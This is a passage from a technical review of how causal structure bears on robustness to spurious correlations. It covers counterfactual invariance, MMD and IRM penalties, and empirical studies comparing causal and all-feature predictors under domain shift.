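In the anticausal graph, every route from $X_{\perp Z}$ to $Z$ passes through the label. Among examples with the same label, $X_{\perp Z}$ therefore gives no information about $Z$, and neither does a prediction based on it:

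$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". If we treat the kind of bird as a cause of the image, a perfect classifier satisfies this condition on Waterbirds, because it recognises a gull on either background. It does not satisfy the simpler condition $f(X) \perp Z$, because its predictions would match the labels, which are "waterbird" for 85% of the training images with water and under 2% of those with land. A classifier that had to predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds could reach at most about 78% accuracy on the training images, compared with 77% for calling every bird a landbird.

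In the causal graph with a confounder $U$, the route is $X_{\perp Z} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$. As with the digit and its rotation, the two causes of $Y$ stay independent until we look at their effect. The signature is now

$$f(X) \perp Z$$

and the conditional version would be a mistake. Suppose half of all reviews are informative, and half are about books, independently of each other. All book reviews are upbeat and no others are. Readers vote a review helpful if it is informative or about a book. A classifier that detects informative reviews gives the same distribution of predictions for upbeat and gloomy reviews. Among the helpful reviews, however, every gloomy one is informative but only half of the upbeat ones are. A developer who required independence within each label would be penalising the classifier for using the right feature.

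In the causal direction, the constraint changes under selection, where an example enters the dataset only if some condition on $Y$ and $Z$ holds. Selection connects $X_{\perp Z}$ to $Z$ through the label, and comparing examples with the same label removes the connection. The constraint is then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, as in the anticausal case. This also requires the association between $Y$ and $Z$ to be purely spurious, which means that once $X_{\perp Z}$ and $Z$ are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

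| Direction | Source of the link between $Y$ and $Z$ | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Confounding, selection or both | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal | Confounding only | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal | Selection only, purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, fairness researchers call the signature $f(X) \perp Z$ demographic parity and the signature $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ equalised odds. The two generally conflict, and on this analysis the causal structure determines which one counterfactual invariance implies.

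### Penalising dependence on the nuisance factor

To push a network towards a signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ from $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)]$$

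where $k$ is a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearly equal values and close to 0 for distant ones. If draws from different distributions resemble each other as much as draws from the same one, the result is 0. For a binary label and nuisance factor, the marginal penalty compares the model's outputs for the two values of $Z$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z = 0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z = 1)\big)$$

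The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label and adds the results:

$$\sum_{y \in \{0, 1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z = 0, Y = y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z = 1, Y = y)\big)$$

Training minimises cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times one of these penalties, estimated on each batch of examples. The model needs $Z$ only during training. Like margin control, this changes only the training objective, but the developer has to know what the nuisance factor is.

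Veitch and colleagues also say when invariance should help in a new domain. The causal graph and the label frequencies must stay the same, and only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule may change. The counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training is then also the best invariant predictor in the new domain. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy in the anticausal case. In the causal case it holds for purely spurious associations that come from selection alone or from confounding alone. Confounding also requires the core feature and the confounder to make separate contributions to the label that add up:

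$$Y = g(X_{\perp Z}) + \tilde{g}(U) + \text{noise}$$

Otherwise, the core feature may relate to the label differently in different domains. For example, if readers found detail helpful in clothing reviews but not in book reviews, detail would predict helpfulness less well on a website that sold more books.

The anticausal result fixes the problem that the Waterbirds example revealed in the original argument about causal direction. When the correlation between the label and the background changes, $p(x \mid y)$ changes but $p(x_{\perp z} \mid y)$ does not. If the label frequencies also stay fixed, Bayes' rule gives the same $p(y \mid x_{\perp z})$ in both domains.

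An invariant classifier can still lose accuracy by ignoring evidence that is reliable in every domain. Suppose the phrase "truly terrifying" occurs only in favourable reviews of horror films. It would be good evidence of a high rating wherever it appeared, but it depends on the genre, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor is the best choice for the worst case if the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label, but they do not claim that this holds in general.

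### Experiments with matching and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT with each penalty at various strengths. Their cleanest experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating as the label. For each review, they tossed a virtual coin to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to add to common words such as "the". They resampled the reviews so that the coin matched the label 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes gave an exact counterfactual version of each review.

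In this anticausal task, the conditional penalty reduced the share of predictions that flipped with the suffix to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty, which does not match the task's causal structure, also encouraged invariance, but it reduced the share only to 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties lowered accuracy.

The next experiment used sentiment as the nuisance factor, with the star rating as a proxy. In the causal task, the label was whether a review had many helpfulness votes. In the anticausal task, it was whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. The researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. In the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made the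 model more sensitive than it was with no penalty. This result is the best evidence that the choice of constraint matters, though swapping adjectives only approximates a change of sentiment.

To test performance in new domains, the researchers varied how often the label agreed with the sentiment, from 30% of reviews in training to as many as 80% in the test sets. A rule that always predicted the opposite of the sentiment would be right for 70% of training reviews but only 20% of reviews in the test set with 80% agreement. The accuracy of the unpenalised models fell steeply as the correlation changed, and on the causal task it ended below the 50% expected from guessing. Models with the matching penalty did somewhat worse on data like the training set but better in the shifted domains. The causal task was partly artificial, because the researchers created the correlation by setting a different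 threshold for "many votes" for each sentiment.

Another experiment used MNLI, which is anticausal because annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair of sentences, which made it perfectly invariant but reduced its worst-group accuracy to 0.

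### Invariant risk minimisation

The MMD penalties need a value of $Z$ for every training example. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead needs training data from several environments, such as different websites or hospitals. It assumes that the core features predict the label in the same way everywhere, while the strength of a shortcut varies. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment at once:

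$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde{w}} R^e(\tilde{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every environment } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Solving this exactly is impractical, so researchers usually use a version called IRMv1. It lets $\Phi$ produce the final output and asks whether multiplying that output by some number $w$ other than 1 would reduce the loss in any environment:

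$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w} \bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Suppose a shortcut agrees with a binary label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in another. It agrees in 80% of the pooled data, so an ordinary classifier that used only the shortcut would assign probability 0.8 to the label it indicates. This is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The derivatives in the IRM penalty are about 0.14 and −0.14, so with $\lambda = 100$ the penalty adds 3.8 to a total loss of about 1.0. A core feature that agreed with the label in 80% of examples in both environments would give the same total loss and no penalty. IRM would therefore strongly favor the core feature, although the two features are equally good under ERM.

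In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRMv1 on text with similar numbers. The three datasets involved predicting the helpfulness of book reviews, the topic of news articles and the genre of films. For each dataset, they created a shortcut in three ways: through the label, through a confounder and through selection. In one setting, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common function words, depending on the label. The test data reversed the correlation. IRM beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training set. The largest gain was in the film task with inserted words, where accuracy on the reversed data rose from 14.7% with ERM to 72.8% with IRM.

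These results may overstate how well IRM works. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, chose $\lambda$ using accuracy on shifted data, and kept the confounder's effect on the label the same in both environments. They report that IRM systematically fails when that effect varies. In the search for $\lambda$, which averaged over different shortcut strengths, ERM did better than IRM in every confounding setting.

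Results were mixed when the shortcuts were less artificial. In biographies where gender correlated with profession, IRM raised average accuracy on data with the correlation reversed from 43.4% to 78.8% across ten pairs of professions. In film reviews with added actors' names, a mild penalty changed accuracy little (74.5% against 73.9%). A stronger penalty made the model much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

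### Why label shift troubles IRM

IRM has particular difficulty with anticausal tasks, which Grunenwald and colleagues explain using Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the sign indicates the illness with probability 0.9 in the clinic but only 0.5 in the screening programme, although the illness produces the sign in the same way in both. If the clinic and the programme are the two training environments, no single classifier based on the sign is optimal in both, so IRM treats the sign as if it were a shortcut.

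Ignoring the sign does not satisfy the original constraint either, because half the patients in the clinic are sick but only 10% of those in the screening programme are, so the best constant prediction also differs between the two. A useless model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 does satisfy IRMv1. Its output is 0 on the scale that $w$ multiplies, so changing $w$ has no effect and the penalty is 0.

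In a causal task, by contrast, a change in the distribution of inputs does not change $p(y \mid x)$, so IRM's assumption can hold even when the label frequencies change as a result. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the labels balanced in every environment, so their success on the anticausal film task does not test whether IRM can handle changing label frequencies. It does suggest that resampling each environment to the same label frequencies before training could partly solve the problem, though the model would still need correcting for the label frequencies in the setting where it is used.

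### Newer methods for anticausal data

Several newer methods build on the conditional signature. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) considers anticausal problems in which the label and input may be linked through confounders, selection or unwanted intermediate variables. It proves that making the prediction independent of every such variable $B$ given the label deals with all of these, provided that developers have measured them all. So a developer who knows that a task is anticausal would not need to know how the spurious correlation arose.

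DISCO measures dependence by distance correlation instead of MMD. Among examples with similar labels, it checks whether those that are far apart in $B$ also tend to have predictions that are far apart. This works for continuous variables, such as the angle of a light, and for several nuisance factors at once. An exact calculation normally needs memory proportional to the cube of the batch size, but a version called sDISCO reduces this to the square.

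The table shows some of the results as percentages. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group. Kavak and colleagues adapted IRM by using groups as environments.

| Method | Waterbirds, balanced accuracy | MNLI, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.0 | 61.6 |
| Conditional MMD | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| IRM, adapted | 85.8 | 73.8 |
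| Group DRO | 86.5 | 75.5 |
| sDISCO | 87.4 | 76.0 |

The conditional MMD penalty barely improved on ordinary training on MNLI, although Veitch and colleagues had found a large gain there. Kavak and colleagues used a smaller language model and a different range of settings, so the benefit may depend on these choices. sDISCO's lead over group DRO is within the variation between runs. Group DRO uses the same nuisance labels but no causal argument, so these results are clearer evidence for labelling the nuisance factor than for knowing the causal direction. The study did not try a penalty mismatched to the causal direction, which would have tested whether the direction matters.

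*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) applies the conditional signature to environments, such as hospitals, instead of a measured nuisance factor. Its method, ACIA, first learns features that may depend on the hospital, then compresses them into features whose average, given the label, is similar across hospitals. ACIA reached 84.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, compared with 65.5% for the best of ten other methods. But several of those methods scored around 40% on a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%, so the gap may be due more to poor training of those methods than to any advantage of ACIA.

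A broader comparison, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It studied "provenance shift", in which the relation between a document's source and its label changes. For example, a hospital's training notes may come mainly from patients with suspected drug problems, while its later notes come from all its patients. A classifier that recognises the hospital's style will then overestimate drug use. For training, the researchers made the label about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the imbalance for testing.

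Across three datasets with two sources each, average worst-group accuracy on the reversed data was 57% for ERM, 58% for a method based on MMD and 59% for IRM. An adversarial method designed to enforce independence from the source given the label reached 56%. Downsampling, which discards training examples until the source and the label are uncorrelated, reached 65%.

Downsampling fits the causal analysis better than this ranking suggests. It can make the label and nuisance factor independent in the training data. In an anticausal task, any predictor that satisfies the conditional signature then also satisfies the marginal one, so the choice between penalties no longer matters. Downsampling uses the same information as the penalties, but it removes the correlation that makes the shortcut useful instead of penalizing the shortcut during training. It also discards data, and the loss grows quickly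 when the nuisance factor has many rare values.

### Where the constraint fails

Every method that penalises dependence on $Z$ requires someone to identify and measure $Z$. When Kavak and colleagues trained a model on artificial images with two nuisance factors, only one of them labelled, the model became less sensitive to both but still relied on them somewhat. The training data must also contain exceptions to the correlation between $Z$ and the label. If every waterbird appeared on water, no penalty could separate the bird from the background without further information.

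Satisfying a signature does not guarantee counterfactual invariance either. Suppose half of all positive reviews and half of all negative reviews are long, and a classifier predicts "helpful" for long positive reviews and short negative ones. It predicts "helpful" for half of the reviews of each sentiment, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. Yet reversing the sentiment of any review, without changing its length, would reverse the prediction. The signature can hold anyway because it only compares groups of reviews, whereas counterfactual invariance requires the prediction for each review to stay the same. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of learning from observed data.

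A penalty also offers no protection against values of $Z$ that never occur in training. It cannot prepare a network trained on centred MNIST for shifted digits, for example, because the training data contain no second position to compare.

The constraint can also be too strict. Veitch and colleagues assume that nothing outside the graph links $X_{\perp Z}$ to $Z$. If a review's topic influenced both its sentiment and other useful parts of its text, those parts would correlate with sentiment without being effects of it, and the penalty would discourage the classifier from using them.

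A more serious mistake is to treat a cause of the label as a nuisance factor. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, discuss diagnosing heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The disease causes changes in the recording, so the task is anticausal. Age also affects the recording, but unlike the background of a bird picture, it affects the probability of disease too. If $V$ is age, the data in a new population $t$ follow

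$$p_t(x, y, v) = p(x \mid y, v)\, p(y \mid v)\, p_t(v)$$

When the population gets older, the disease becomes more common, which breaks the assumption of fixed label frequencies. Then neither $p(y \mid x)$ nor an age-invariant predictor is generally reliable. But $p(y \mid x, v)$ stays the same, so the model should receive age as an input.

Blaas and colleagues show in a simulation how much this can matter. High readings indicated disease when $V$ was 0, and low readings did when $V$ was 1. As $V = 1$ became more common, a classifier without access to $V$ eventually did worse than guessing, and one trained to be invariant to $V$ was not robust either. A classifier that received $V$ stayed optimal. Including $V$ gave a small and inconsistent gain on real electrocardiograms, even when the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%. But including $V$ is not a safe default, because in another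 simulation, where the link between $V$ and the label was only spurious, the classifier that received $V$ was not robust, and the invariant one did slightly better than the ordinary classifier.

Deciding the causal direction can be just as difficult. Grunenwald and colleagues treat predicting a news article's topic as causal, because the content determines the category. They treat predicting a film's genre from a plot description as anticausal, because the genre shapes the description. One could argue the reverse in both cases, since an editor may commission a sports article and a website may assign a genre after reading the plot.

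Some inputs include both causes and effects of the label, such as a patient's risk factors and symptoms for a disease. Suppose the hospital is the nuisance factor and a confounder links it to the disease. Risk factors are independent of the hospital across all patients, but not among patients with the same diagnosis. The reverse is true of symptoms. A good predictor that uses both will generally satisfy neither independence condition, even if the hospital doesn't affect any of its inputs.

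## The view that causal knowledge rarely improves accuracy in new domains

Sceptics argue that constraints based on causal structure usually don't improve accuracy in new domains, because ordinary training on every available feature does at least as well. The constraints also require someone to supply the causal knowledge, and they prevent the classifier from using evidence that helps on the training distribution. Sceptics accept the theorems behind the constraints but doubt that real datasets meet the assumptions.

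Early evidence for this view came from image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several domains. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Under a common procedure, carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the best of the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since a developer has no labelled data from the new domain to tune it on.

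This left open whether causal features don't help or the algorithms didn't find them. Choosing the causal features by hand tests more directly whether they help.

### Sorting the features of sixteen tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets with natural domain changes. The columns record features such as age and education, so the researchers could consult medical and social research on which ones affect the label.

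A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and there is little case for the label affecting it. The larger set of arguably causal features also includes those with a plausible but uncertain effect on the label and those that the label may influence in turn. A feature counted as anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. The remaining features have no obvious causal link to the label.

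In the diabetes task, the label is whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. Only four of the 25 features count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The six anticausal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart attacks and health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured.

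The table shows six of the tasks. The arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Difference between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | Race |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | Body mass index |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | Region of the United States |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | Region of the United States |
| Correct answers in an online learning tool (ASSISTments) | 15 | 13 | 9 | School |
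| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Type of insurance |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model if the task had one training domain and 23 if it had several. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. They tried 50 settings of each, chose the best using held-out data from the training domains, and then measured accuracy in both the training and new domains. The main results come from 42,000 models, and the robustness checks used another 460,000.

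### Accuracy with and without the non-causal features

Models using all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, in both the training and new domains. Models using the arguably causal features matched or beat those using only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Nastl and Hardt found the same overall pattern with balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

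In seven tasks, models using only causal features lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than models using all features. They lost clearly less only when predicting death in hospital, where the causal model gave the majority answer, which avoids shortcuts but is of little use to a doctor.

The results for anticausal features are more surprising. In the five tasks with anticausal features, models using only those features did no better in the training domains than a constant prediction. In two of these tasks, the models did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

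A feature that doesn't improve accuracy alone can improve it when combined with other features, because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes, and high cholesterol triples the odds of having it. Someone with high cholesterol then has a 29% chance of diabetes, so a classifier that uses only cholesterol predicts "no diabetes" for everyone. But if a person's other features already suggest a 40% chance, high cholesterol raises it to 67% and changes the prediction.

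Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM and four other causally motivated training methods. None beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of these tasks. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have learned something close to the hand-picked causal features, or may have predicted poorly.

Algorithms for discovering causes from data did not help either. The PC algorithm, which uses tests of conditional independence, found causes in only four of 14 tasks. It listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, and high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although the researchers had classified both as effects. In a preliminary run on 1,000 examples, another algorithm identified only being born in South Dakota as a cause of unemployment.

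### Sorting errors and the ASSISTments exception

Nobody knows the true causal graph for these tasks, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether putting a few features in the wrong causal category could explain their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added excluded features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. ASSISTments was the only task where any of the smaller sets clearly beat the full set in the new domain.

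The ASSISTments task is to predict whether a student at a new school will solve a problem on the first attempt. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. This is odd because the skill clearly affects whether a student succeeds.

Nastl and Hardt do not explain this exception, but they note that the mix of skills differs significantly between the training and test schools. The model may have had too few examples of the skills common at the test schools, or the same skill may have been easier at some schools than at others. Either way, the one feature whose removal clearly helped was a cause of the label, so the exception is not evidence for keeping only causes.

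### Large interventions and reweighted populations

The theory behind causal predictors concerns the worst case. Suppose that the input contains every direct cause of the label, that the mechanism producing the label never changes, and that domains differ only through interventions on the features. The causal predictor then satisfies

$$\theta^{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

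where $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions that result from all such interventions, however large. No other predictor has a lower worst-case loss.

A small example shows how much the size of the intervention matters. Let $Y = C + \text{noise}$ and $E = Y + \text{noise}$, where both noise terms have variance 1. Predicting $Y$ from its cause $C$ gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both $C$ and the effect $E$ is $(C + E)/2$, which has an error of 0.5.

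Suppose every value of $E$ is higher by $\delta$ in a new domain. The error of the two-feature predictor becomes $0.5 + \delta^2/4$, which exceeds 1 once $\delta$ is greater than about 1.4 and grows without limit as $\delta$ increases. The causal predictor's error stays at 1, so it is the safe choice if $\delta$ could be anything, but it is less accurate if $\delta$ is usually small. If only the distribution of $C$ changes, the two-feature predictor remains better however large the change.

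Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in simulations. Using all features worked best except when a strong shift affected only the anticausal features, in which case using only the causal features did better.

Their explanation for the real datasets is that many domains may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If each combination of features $x$ becomes more or less common by a positive factor $w(x)$, then

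$$q(x, y) = w(x)\, p(x, y) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$$

Under covariate shift, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in every other, so a developer should approximate that predictor as well as possible using all the features.

The argument requires weights that depend only on the features, so it fails under label shift. In the earlier medical example, the same sign becomes weaker evidence of illness as the illness becomes rarer.

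When the argument does apply, dropping features can make a predictor less stable. Write $x_C$ for the causal features in the table and $x_R$ for the rest. In the new domain,

$$q(y \mid x_C) = \sum_{x_R} p(y \mid x_C, x_R)\, q(x_R \mid x_C)$$

The relation between education and diabetes, for example, depends on how common obesity is at each level of education. If that changes between domains, a model that uses education but not obesity will be wrong, while a model that uses both may remain correct. This could help explain why the causal features often lost more accuracy.

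### Hidden causes and their proxies

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounders cause much of the shift in these datasets. In their example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and whether a household receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, then $p(x)$, $p(y)$, $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x \mid y)$ can all change at once. The joint distribution of features and label given the confounder stays fixed, but nobody observes the confounder.

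A feature that has no effect on the label can still help predict it if the feature is a proxy for something hidden. Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time to see which ones helped. Opinions on issues such as gun control helped predict who voted, perhaps because they indicate social groups with different attitudes to civic duty. The hospital, a standard example of a nuisance factor in medical imaging, helped predict sepsis and may have indicated which patients were at higher risk. The domains in the sepsis task differed by length of stay in intensive care, so the task did not test whether models transfer to a new hospital.

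Reddy and colleagues also compared the three feature sets on several TableShift datasets. The table shows average percentage accuracy in new domains over five random choices of settings. VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
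| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For four of the five methods, nearly all the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features gives XGBoost another 0.3 points and makes three of the other methods slightly worse. Nastl and Hardt similarly found that models using the full and arguably causal sets lost indistinguishable amounts of accuracy between domains in 15 of 16 tasks. The strictly causal sets probably did badly largely because they left out real causes, such as obesity in the diabetes task. The evidence against using only features that are certainly causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence against preferring features that are plausibly causes.

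The evidence that hidden confounding causes the shift is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the domain gives about the label once the features are known. Their estimates were about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so these estimates cannot be right. Even accurate estimates would not identify the cause of the shift. If states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, $p(y \mid x)$ will differ between them even without a hidden confounder.

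Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain more clearly when a proxy helps. In their example, the label has two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but the model has access only to $C_2$ and a proxy $X$. The label is $C_1 + C_2$ plus noise, and the proxy is $C_1 - C_2$ plus separate noise.

Suppose the causes and noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a developer fits both predictors to unperturbed data. The predictors' mean squared errors in a new domain would be as follows.

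| Change in the new domain | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The mean of $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise with variance 4 in $X$ | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The predictor that uses only the observed cause is far more vulnerable to a change in the hidden cause, because it cannot detect the change. It does better only when the proxy becomes unreliable.

Zuo and Wang propose using several training domains to learn when to keep a proxy, then deciding from unlabelled inputs in the new domain. In the example, the variance of $X$ could rise because the proxy has become noisy or because $C_1$ varies more, which would make $X$ more useful. Both changes would have exactly the same effect on the observed inputs, so no method can distinguish them from unlabelled inputs alone.

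In a test on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicted from the weather, the new method had an error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all the features. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only features whose relation to the outcome is stable, found no such features, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. A model that adjusted all its coefficients to each day's weather had the lowest error, 30.37. On census data about income, the new method improved on ordinary regression only from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a small difference compared with the variation between groups of test states.

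### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

ERM may look good because relying on shortcuts does not lower accuracy on the tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about many popular benchmarks. On these datasets, models more accurate in the training domains also tend to be more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If relying on shortcuts lowered accuracy in the new domain, some of the models that gained most from them in training should have done worse there.

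A shortcut can still be useful in a new domain where its correlation with the label is weaker. Suppose a shortcut predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in training and 85% of the time in a new domain, while the core feature does so 80% of the time in both. A model that uses only the shortcut is still more accurate in the new domain than one that uses only the core feature. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a dataset can reliably test causal representations only if the non-causal correlation reverses in the new domain or becomes noisy enough.

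Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and find that most of the leading datasets they examined do not appear to meet them. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, the collection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their study. The same article describes a model for diagnosing collapsed lungs that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model might work well at another hospital whose images also include many treated patients, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

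A benchmark's average may also hide harmful cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training domains did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes one example, in which chest X-ray models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for such groups could pick up some chance patterns, but chance is a less likely explanation when the patients in a group share a recognisable condition.

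These findings make benchmark scores weaker evidence that shortcuts do little harm, but they do not show that causal methods would do better. A benchmark containing only reversed correlations would favour those methods by design, and it would not measure how often such reversals happen in practice. Nastl and Hardt think proponents of causal methods bear the burden of finding real datasets where the methods work.

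Some successes come from artificial data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a test on coloured MNIST digits, where the colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in two training environments but 10% in the test data. A method that infers the causal structure and chooses a matching constraint reached 45.2% accuracy, against 27.2% for ERM. IRM did worse than ERM because it imposed the constraint for a different causal structure. This supports the claim that the choice of constraint matters, but the task has only two classes, so even the best method did worse than random guessing.

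*CAFE* (2026) offers a more realistic counterexample. Its method builds new features from existing columns, guided by an approximate causal structure. On census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when the test data came from Texas or Ohio instead of California, or from 2018 instead of 2014. In two of the three shifts, a competing method that built features from correlations did worse than using the raw columns. This suggests that causal knowledge can help when developers use it as a guide instead of discarding every column that is not a cause.

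### From tables to photographs

Nastl and Hardt's results do not transfer directly to image classification, because their causal features differ from core features. In digit recognition, the intended digit causes the strokes on the page, so a rule that kept only causes of the label would throw away the whole image. Schölkopf and colleagues do not recommend such a rule, and Veitch and colleagues penalise dependence on a chosen nuisance factor while allowing the classifier to use other effects of the label.

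Ignoring non-causal information also reduces accuracy more in some tasks than in others. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a model that relies only on core factors is optimal in a new domain. The label must depend only on the core factors, and the image must reveal enough about them. The model must also have the lowest possible loss in training, and every core factor in the new domain must occur in the training data. Classifying clear photographs of gulls may come close to meeting these conditions. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking leave great uncertainty about whether someone has diabetes, so a proxy for the missing causes is much more useful in predicting diabetes.

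Tables also avoid part of the problem that image networks face. Each column represents something meaningful that a person chose to record, whereas an image network has to form its own features from pixels and may form a background detector more easily than a bird detector. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other kinds of data, and mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals. Their experiments also compare sets of features rather than generative and discriminative training, so they cannot show whether modelling how an image arose would make a classifier depend less on the background.

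Nastl and Hardt identify two cases where causal modelling might help, even in tabular medical data. In the first, a model predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. If doctors sent them home because of this correlation, these patients would lose the care that had lowered their death rate.

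In the second case, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance fell sharply after the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but it held up well when the researchers grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts chosen by experts. Nastl and Hardt say this would support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation is that the grouping gave each measurement the same name before and after the change.

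## Would a perfectly trained classifier still use the nuisance factor?

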